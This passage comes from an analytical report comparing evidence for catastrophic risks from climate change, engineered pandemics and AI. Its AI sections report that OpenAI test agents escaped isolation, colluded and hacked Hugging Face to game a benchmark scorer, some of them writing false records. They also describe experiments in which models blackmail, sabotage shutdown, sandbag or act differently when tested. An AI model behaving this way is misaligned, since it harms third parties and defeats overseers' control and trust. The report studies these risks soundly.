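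2.8 × 7.8 ≈ 22 billion tonnes,

or about half of what people emitted that year. Land and oceans absorbed the rest. This sum also helps to show that people caused the increase. If land and oceans were releasing more carbon dioxide than they took in, the air would have gained more than people emitted, and it gained much less.

The world was about 1.47°C warmer between January and September 2026 than in the late nineteenth century, according to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026). The past twelve years are the twelve warmest on record. Part of this year's heat comes from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and releases heat from the ocean. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the European Union's climate service sees a more than 99% chance that warming for the whole year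 will average above 1.5°C. It puts El Niño's extra contribution at 0.1°C to 0.2°C.

One year above 1.5°C does not break the Paris Agreement limit, which applies to the long-term average. The Global Carbon Project estimates that long-term warming would reach that limit after another 150 billion tonnes of emissions, or less than four years at the current rate. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, those emissions would add about 0.07°C. The 1.5°C limit is a political target, and the climate at 1.6°C would be only a little worse unless some part of the system has a tipping point in between.

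Ocean temperatures are a steadier guide to warming than air temperatures, because the oceans take up about 90% of the excess heat. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) says that preliminary data point to a tenth consecutive year of record ocean heat. 潘 reports that sea level rose by 2.4 millimetres a year in the first decade of satellite measurements and by 3.9 millimetres a year in the latest one. The faster rise is consistent with the measured warming, because water expands as it warms and melting ice adds to it.

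Heat also kills people, but doctors seldom record it as the cause of death, because most victims already have heart or lung disease. Researchers therefore usually work out how daily deaths rise with temperature, and then estimate how hot each day would have been without climate change. They compare the death tolls with and without climate change, and attribute the difference to warming.

Modest warming can account for most heat deaths. In a hypothetical city, 100 people normally die each day, and five more die for every degree the temperature rises above 28°C. On a day that reaches 30°C, heat kills ten people. Without 1.4°C of warming, the same day would have reached 28.6°C and heat would have killed three, so warming caused seven of the ten deaths.

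Heat killed 710,000 people in 2023, and researchers attribute more than 70% of those deaths to human-caused climate change, according to The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’*. The figures come from the Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), by 146 experts who track the effects of climate change on health. They imply that human-caused climate change accounted for roughly 500,000 heat deaths that year, or a little under 1% of all deaths worldwide. NDTV Profit's *Earth's Heat Imbalance Hits Record High* (2026) cites a preliminary WMO figure of more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe in 2026, to which heatwaves, drought and wildfires all contributed.

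The estimate of 500,000 is uncertain, partly because many hot, poor countries keep incomplete records of deaths and researchers have to fill the gaps with data from elsewhere. It also leaves out the people saved by milder winters, and cold still kills more people than heat in most estimates. Nor does it include deaths from hunger, floods or infections that warming made worse, which are harder to attribute. Deaths from storms, floods and droughts have fallen greatly over the past century because governments got better at forecasting and at moving people out of danger. This supports the view that adaptation can outpace moderate warming, at least where it is funded. The Straits Times reports that only 56 of the World Health Organization's 194 members have adapted their health and warning systems to extreme events.

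Fossil fuels now kill more people through dirty air than through heat. The Lancet Countdown puts deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution at 2.73 million a year, about five times its estimate of deaths from climate-related heat. The pollution deaths are a strong reason to burn less coal, but they aren't evidence that climate change could cause a global catastrophe. If people stopped burning fossil fuels, the soot would clear within weeks, but the warming would last for centuries.

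#### AI's share of emissions

AI adds to emissions through the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and in 2025 it projected about 945 for 2030. At the world average of roughly 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, data centres caused about 0.22 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, or 0.5% of the world total. If they reach 945 terawatt-hours and electricity gets no cleaner, they will emit the equivalent of about 1% of today's total.

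Even that figure overstates AI's share, since data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments, though it leaves out the emissions from making chips and buildings. Based on the warming caused per tonne, the 2025 emissions add about 0.0001°C. Growth of 17% in a year matters a great deal to a town whose grid is already at capacity, and it makes national climate targets harder to meet. But the case that AI could cause a global catastrophe has very little to do with its electricity use.

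### Laboratory accidents and weapons programmes

The closest thing to a man-made pandemic is probably the influenza of 1977. That year H1N1 flu, which had disappeared from people two decades earlier, turned up in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Its genes were almost the same as those of strains from about 1950. Influenza mutates constantly as it passes between people, so a virus that had changed so little in 27 years had almost certainly been kept frozen for most of that time. It mainly infected people under about 25, who had been born too late to have immunity. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people.

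Nobody knows exactly how the virus got out. It may have escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a vaccine that contained live virus, so research or vaccine work probably started a pandemic. The virus was natural, and the pandemic was mild by the standards of influenza because older people were already immune.

The following year smallpox escaped in Birmingham, England, months after the world's last natural case. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died in September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it and survived. Officials traced and vaccinated hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended. An official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but other experts disputed this, and the route is still uncertain.

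The SARS coronavirus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year of the 2003 epidemic, each time by infecting researchers. The researchers in Singapore and Taiwan infected no one else. In Beijing, two laboratory workers fell ill in the spring of 2004. One of them infected her mother and a nurse, and the nurse infected others. Nine people caught the disease and the mother died. The authorities stopped the spread by isolating contacts. SARS was easier to contain than influenza because people were most infectious when they were already very ill, so isolating the sick worked well.

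These accidents show that dangerous viruses escape from laboratories in rich, well-organised countries, and that laboratory workers can carry them home. They also show that public health services can stop an outbreak when they recognise it early and the virus spreads slowly enough. None of these viruses was engineered. An engineered virus would escape by the same routes, but how far it would spread depends on properties that no past accident has tested.

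#### States and terrorists

Governments have tried to make biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans them and then secretly enlarged its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Defectors later said the programme had produced smallpox in large quantities and worked on altering viruses. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

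Anthrax is a bacterium that hardly ever passes from person to person, which kept the disaster local. Smallpox does spread, and it infected ten people and killed three in the Soviet town of Aralsk in 1971. A senior Soviet health official said many years later that a weapons test had caused the outbreak, though some researchers doubt his account. The Soviet programme is good evidence that a state will hide such work for years, even after promising not to do it. It is much weaker evidence of what engineering can achieve, because the claims about altered viruses come largely from a few defectors and no one is known to have released such a virus.

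The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a private group that wanted mass death. It had trained scientists and a lot of money. In the early 1990s its members tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but killed nobody, as far as investigators could establish. Some of them went to Zaire in 1992, reportedly to look for Ebola, and apparently came back without it. In 1995 the cult released sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people.

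Aum's failure with biological weapons shows that intent and money are not enough. Sceptics take it as proof that such weapons are beyond the reach of terrorists, but it is weak evidence of what a better group could do now, because Aum was only one group, working with the biology of more than thirty years ago. The case is still worrying because it proves that people with such aims exist.

#### COVID-19

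Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Many of the first known patients in Wuhan had visited or lived near a market that sold live wild animals. Samples from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The first SARS virus reached people through the animal trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors looking for a link to the market may have missed patients elsewhere. Wuhan also has a major institute that studied related viruses, and China has not released all the records showing what the institute was working on.

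In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that most of the available evidence suggests that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had withheld. The American intelligence agencies are divided, and most of those that favour one explanation do so with low confidence. The CIA began to favour a laboratory leak in January 2025. The agencies agree that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all of them think it was not genetically engineered.

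COVID-19 gives a sense of scale, whatever its origin. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died in normal years, or about 0.2% of humanity. This figure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it is nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. A pandemic would have to kill more than fifty times as many people to reach 10% of humanity. That could happen if the death rate were much higher and the response no better. No modern society has faced such a disease, so the worst that people have experienced in living memory is a poor guide to how they would behave.

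### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

The largest AI incident so far began in July 2026 with a test at OpenAI. The company started tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer, such as running programs, instead of only answering questions. It ran them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit known weaknesses in software, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do. OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

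OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test material into a public collection. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other third-party systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief says in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) that the customer had left that system open to anyone on the internet. None of these accounts mentions any injury or death.

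OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 11 July, at the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board took part.

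#### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents had an impossible task. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they had read a description of the benchmark and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they hoped to learn how the scorer worked from Hugging Face's private data.

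The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check the method, so they gained nothing by the attack. OpenAI gives looking up solutions as a primary cause, while Wijk and colleagues say that most of the effort went into understanding the scorer. The disagreement is small, since both describe agents trying to get a good mark for work they had not done.

The agents often recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents joined because they expected the results to help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused, and it called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which is included in the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

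About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small-scale false records of what an agent had done. In these cases, the false records were meant to fool the scorer rather than a person. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record also misleads any person who reads it.

Two cautions apply to all these conclusions. Investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, and such reasoning may not fully explain an AI system's behaviour. The inquiry was also narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked investigators to study only the events between 7 and 13 July, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The inquiry therefore did not cover similar behaviour that had appeared during training in May and June.

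This gap matters because the behaviour probably came from training. OpenAI's review found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that fed into the main model, and that training then rewarded it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks outsiders should examine next, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody outside the company has answered either question yet.

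#### Two other cases

On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic said the tests had been set up wrongly. If a model has good reason to treat a real company as a practice target, it may be doing what its developers asked, and the fault lies with them. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of wrong goals than the Hugging Face attack, where agents noted that the target was out of bounds.

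The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since tested for such behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, and the attacks harmed no real systems. These results don't measure how often the released model would do this in ordinary use, but they suggest that the Hugging Face attack was more than a freak event and that more capable models don't necessarily behave better.

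#### Misalignment or poor security

Some analysts regard the Hugging Face attack mainly as a failure of security. *An AI security facepalm*, from the consultancy Forrester, describes models that pursued a narrow goal by exploiting a series of weaknesses. A lot of evidence supports this view. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet as early as May, but the managers who handled the later alarm did not know how important those observations were. Better isolation would have prevented the episode.

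*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. That is a little unfair to the company, which lists cheating and unauthorised communication among the causes and calls the incident a "warning shot". But the commentary is right that fixing the leaks would not change the agents' inclinations.

Poor security explains how the agents could attack Hugging Face, and misalignment explains why they did. The agent that refused had met the same weak defences, so those defences don't explain why the others attacked. The agents were misaligned under this report's definition, because OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks and they were trying to look as if they had.

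This misalignment was limited, however, since the agents were trying to score well on a test, not take over the world. OpenAI had also asked them to break into software, with reduced safeguards and no acceptable way to give up. Most relevant to the takeover argument, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence, and nobody had trained the agents to seek power, though the behavior lasted only days and served a trivial purpose.

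### How far each record goes

Deaths are the simplest common measure. The table compares each event's death toll with 800 million, or 10% of humanity.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Heat deaths due to climate change, 2023 | 500,000 | 0.06% |
| Influenza of 1977 | 700,000 | 0.09% |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | 14.9 million | 1.9% |
| AI agent incidents, 2026 | None reported | 0% |

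The table understates the climate threat in one way, because heat kills people every year. At the 2023 rate, heat deaths would take 1,600 years to reach the threshold of 800 million. Warming will raise the rate, but the rate would have to be about twenty times higher to reach the threshold within 80 years. The observed deaths therefore show a serious and growing harm, but they are not direct evidence for a catastrophe on that scale. Such a catastrophe would have to come from the later steps, in which food supplies and governments fail together, and nobody has observed those on a world scale.

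People have observed every step of an engineered pandemic except the first, in which someone makes a virus that is both highly contagious and very deadly. Viruses have escaped from laboratories, and a new virus has spread around the world before vaccines were ready. COVID-19 is the strongest evidence here, even if it came from an animal, because it shows what happens after a new virus starts to spread.

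A death toll of zero is weak evidence about the danger of AI, because the main fear is a loss of control. Some loss of control did occur in July. The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI began to stop them on 19 July, so for eleven days they acted against its intentions without it understanding what was going on. But OpenAI could still switch them off once it noticed. To cause a catastrophe, a loss of control would have to continue after the developer noticed it, and no known incident has come close to that.

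### What near-misses can prove

A near-miss can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents in separate test environments can join forces, which a developer might have denied before 2026. The Birmingham case disproved the belief that a respected university could keep smallpox safely inside one laboratory. Refuting such claims is useful because people often rely on them when deciding how much to spend on protection.

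Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is much harder. That chance is the expected number of accidents multiplied by the chance that an accident turns into a disaster, and near-misses provide information mostly about the first number. The SARS escapes involved three laboratories, and in one case the virus spread to the public, causing a small local outbreak. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that an escape causes even an outbreak of that size runs from about 1% to 91%.

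Aviation investigators can estimate how often a near-collision becomes a crash because they have records of many near-collisions and enough crashes. No engineered pandemic or AI takeover has occurred, so recording more near-misses would not make a similar estimate possible for either.

The lack of a disaster is itself evidence, but weak evidence. If the chance of an event is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Scientists have been able to transfer genes between organisms since 1973, and in the 53 years since then no engineered virus is known to have caused a pandemic. Setting

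(1 − p)⁵³ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 5.5%. At any higher yearly risk, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The record therefore counts strongly against a risk above 5.5% a year, but a risk of 1% a year would have left the same clean record 59% of the time, and most people would find 1% a year alarming. For AI the calculation is almost useless. Companies have used capable agents for about two years, and two quiet years are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 78%. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same, when both biology and AI are changing quickly.

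The record of past survival is also biased as evidence about extinction risk. Observers can only exist in a world where extinction has not yet happened, however likely it was, so our survival so far is less reassuring than it seems. This bias does not apply to smaller catastrophes, which would leave many survivors to record them.

How a near-miss ended can be more informative than the fact that it happened. In Birmingham and Beijing, officials found the contacts and stopped the disease, which is some reason to trust the same methods against a similar virus. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues explain that activity fell on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had finished and the agents had found little that helped them with the scorer. The attack had largely faded by the time OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had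 made it public. OpenAI's monitoring did catch the later intrusion into its own network, but agents with more time or a better reason to continue might not have stopped their attack on Hugging Face.

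## What controlled experiments show

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one factor, hold the others fixed and compare the results. Virologists can do this with a dangerous virus and laboratory animals, but they can't release the virus among people to see how far it spreads. AI researchers can run the same system thousands of times at little cost, but the argument that AI could take over is about systems more capable than any that exist today. Climate scientists can't compare the Earth with an identical planet where people never burned coal. Experiments in all three fields can therefore test the early steps in the argument for how a catastrophe would happen much better than the late ones.

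### The Pinatubo eruption

In 1859 John Tyndall passed radiant heat through a tube of carbon dioxide and showed that the gas absorbed some of it, which is the first step in the argument that carbon emissions warm the planet. Agronomists have since blown extra carbon dioxide over wheat in open fields. The wheat produced more grain, but the grain contained about 9% less zinc. These experiments cannot show how much the whole planet warms, because that depends on how oceans, clouds and water vapour respond together. To test climate models, researchers need an event that disturbs the climate suddenly and strongly enough to measure.

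The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 gave climate modellers an experiment. It left a haze of fine droplets high in the atmosphere, which reflected sunlight back into space. *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, a 1992 article in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that modellers were so interested because they could check their forecasts of the volcano's effect within a year or two, while they would have to wait many years to check their forecasts of man-made warming.

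James Hansen's group at NASA made its forecast before the main cooling arrived. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) assumed a haze nearly twice as thick as that from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano. The group's model predicted that cooling would begin late in 1991, outweigh the warming from an El Niño by the middle of 1992, and peak late that year. According to *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, Hansen expected the world to cool by about half a degree.

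*The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, found that the average surface temperature fell by up to 0.5°C for some months in mid-1992. The drop was about as large as the model had predicted, but the low point came somewhat early. The model was less accurate for individual regions. In the two northern winters after the eruption, changes in the winds made the continents warmer than the model had predicted.

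A model can get one number right by luck, so a later test of the mechanism is at least as important. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and cold air holds less of it. If the models are right, the atmosphere should have dried as it cooled after the eruption, and the drying should have cooled it further. Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, showed that their model reproduced the drying that instruments had recorded. They then ran the model without this feedback, which showed how much the drying had amplified the cooling. The same feedback amplifies warming when carbon dioxide heats the air, so the model's success here is good evidence for an important part of the warming forecasts.

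Pinatubo gives much less information about climate sensitivity. At its thickest, the haze cut the energy that the Earth absorbed by roughly 3 watts per square metre, while doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9. If climate sensitivity is 3°C, a permanent loss of 3 watts would eventually cool the surface by

3 ÷ 3.9 × 3°C ≈ 2.3°C.

The measured cooling was about a fifth of that, because the haze fell out of the air within a few years, before the oceans could adjust. Models with fairly different sensitivities predict similar results for such a short shock, so the eruption is weak evidence about which model is right. It also provides no evidence about whether ice sheets have tipping points or how governments cope with several bad harvests at once.

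### Altered viruses in the laboratory

In February 2001, Australian researchers looking for a contraceptive to control wild mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus (Harris, Acton and Lin, *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*). The altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox does not make people ill, but it is related to smallpox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the fear that somebody could alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the vaccine.

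This result in mice is evidence against the reassuring claim that modifying a virus nearly always weakens it. The researchers unintentionally made the virus deadlier. But a virus must also spread easily to cause a pandemic, and deaths among infected mice do not show how easily it spreads. Researchers also cannot assume that a human vaccine would fail as the mouse vaccine did, and no ethical experiment could test this.

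Scientists disagreed about whether the researchers should have published. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same mistake with a contagious virus. Critics replied that information about making a relative of smallpox deadlier could only do harm. Another team at the same institution thought nobody should have done the experiment, because the result was predictable. Some security experts welcomed the experiment because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

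#### Bird flu in ferrets

A much larger dispute began ten years later over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003, a fatality rate of 53%. The true rate is probably lower, since people with mild infections are less likely to see a doctor. H5N1 did not pass easily from person to person, and some virologists doubted that it ever could.

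Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tested this in ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how both teams produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. The results disproved the claim that such a virus could not spread among mammals, but they did not show how likely the change was to happen in nature or whether the viruses would spread well among people.

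None of the ferrets that caught the viruses through the air died. That fits the tendency for viruses to become less deadly as they spread more easily. But the teams used only a few animals of one species, and a virus that is mild in ferrets can still be dangerous to people. The experiments didn't produce a virus that was both highly contagious and very deadly, but they don't show that such a virus is impossible.

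#### The moratorium

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals leave out some details of the experiments. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days. The World Health Organization then called for full publication once security and communication problems had been dealt with, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In March 2012 the American panel reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both had appeared by the end of June.

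The pause lasted about a year instead of the planned 60 days. Medical Xpress (2012) reported the arguments over ending it. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the work, wanted it to continue until the government had settled some policy questions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his Harvard colleague Barry Bloom wanted the risks and benefits explicitly assessed before anyone worked on such viruses. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that scientists who already had approval should be free to start again. When 40 researchers ended the pause in January 2013, they cited "a public-health responsibility to resume this important work", the New York Academy of Sciences reported.

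Supporters of the experiments mainly argued that health officials could watch for the dangerous changes in viruses carried by wild birds if they knew what to look for. Opponents said that the experiments had created a danger that might never have arisen otherwise, and that published details would help anyone who wanted to cause harm. The disagreement depends on how likely an accident or misuse is and how many lives better surveillance would save, which experiments on ferrets don't measure.

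The dispute resumed in 2014, after leading American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered virus, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories were safe enough. Epstein recounts that a group of scientists called for a halt to making potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Another group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to measure. In October the government stopped funding some of these experiments while it worked out new rules.

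If the benefits can't be estimated, it is hard to know whether they justify even a small chance of a pandemic. The critics could not reliably estimate the accident risk either. Virology is unusual because an experiment can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, though the attack on Hugging Face also began as a test.

### Viral genomes designed by AI

In 2025 researchers used AI to write the complete genomes of working viruses for the first time. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and can't infect people. The team posted a preliminary version of the work, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025. The journal Science published the final paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues (2026), on 6 August 2026.

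Genome language models work somewhat like chatbots, but they learn from DNA sequences instead of text and predict which DNA letters are likely to follow others. Researchers started from ΦX174, a well-known phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the models produced roughly 300 candidate genomes, and 16 of them (about 5%) gave viruses that could infect the bacterium *E. coli*. Some of these viruses killed the bacteria faster than ΦX174 does, and mixtures of them overcame three bacterial strains that ΦX174 could not kill. Doctors may one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

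Some designs did better than the natural virus they came from. This matters for the argument about engineered viruses because it shows that a designer can sometimes improve on what natural selection produces. But the designs were compared with only one phage, against bacteria in a laboratory, where a virus does not have to survive in the open or get past an immune system.

Designing a human pathogen would be much harder. ΦX174 has about 5,400 letters of DNA, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters and smallpox has nearly 190,000. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the computing needed to design them. CAS was discussing phage therapy, but any larger virus would pose a similar problem. The new phages also infected only the original's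 host, so the experiment is not evidence that AI can adapt a virus to a different kind of host.

The team also left viruses that cause disease out of the models' training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it works only if everyone who builds these models takes it. Because of the omission, the 5% success rate can't be used to predict how such a model would perform on a human virus.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

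Many people who couldn't use a genome model could use a chatbot. The concern is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. AI systems score very well on written questions about virology, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and practice. A randomised trial can test whether the systems' written knowledge helps people do that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without teachers on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known sequence. The tasks used harmless materials.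 The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. With so few successes, the difference means very little, and two more in the AI group would have reversed it. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that could plausibly have been due to chance.

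Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with AI (interval 7% to 26%). Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

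The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent at virology. More than 90% of the participants failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. The researchers had the models' safety filters turned off, so the filters do not explain the failures. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks passed.

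The null result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a substantial one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps, which suggests that some of its members might have finished with more time.

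GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Later models may make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and users may get better at asking for help. But a chatbot can't do the physical work, so better written answers may not bring an equal improvement in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

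An average is also poor evidence about the few people who matter most for malicious use. Most people who want to cause a pandemic will fail with or without AI, so the risk depends on the rare person with skill, patience and equipment. The trial included no experts, and AI might help them more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Tests of deception and resistance in AI models

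Researchers can put an AI model in an invented situation, repeat it hundreds of times and vary one detail at a time. In June 2025, Anthropic reported such an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new plans. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

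Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might read that a high score on a chemistry test would prevent its release, and give wrong answers on purpose. Across a broad set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

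#### Whether the models knew

Models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it suspicious in some of them may also have changed its behaviour.

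OpenAI and Apollo varied how aware the models were of being tested and found that greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Their training against deception had made the models more likely to mention that they might be in a test. Some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than greater honesty, and the researchers could not fully separate the two.

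These results are relevant to Carlsmith's premise about systems that look safe in testing and seek power in use. Some models can already tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently as a result, at least some of the time. The experiments do not show that the models hide a long-term plan. A model may behave better in a test simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

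#### Contrived settings

The usual criticism is that researchers build these situations to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left its models few other ways to reach their goals, and that it knew of no such blackmail in real use. A real inbox would rarely contain both a threat and the perfect means of countering it within a few messages. The experiment measures how often a model resorts to blackmail in that situation, not how often the situation arises. If one agent in a million encountered it, a rate of 96% would mean about one blackmail attempt per million agents.

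A model might also treat such a neat story as fiction and act as the plot seems to require, in which case the experiment exaggerates the danger. But if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, an unrealistic setting should make the danger look smaller than it is. The figures for Claude Opus 4 favour the second possibility, though some models could do the first and others the second.

A more specific weakness of the shutdown experiment is that Palisade told the models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't make clear which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind rewrote the instructions so that the shutdown clearly came first, and the models they tested stopped interfering. For those models, confusion about the task explains the result better than self-preservation does. Palisade later found other models that interfered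 even when explicitly told not to, at rates of up to 97% under some conditions, so confusion is not a complete explanation.

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared the whole field to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. This criticism is fair for reports of a single alarming transcript, but it applies less to experiments with controls. Anthropic ran versions in which nobody threatened to replace the model and its goals did not conflict with the company's, and the blackmail almost disappeared.

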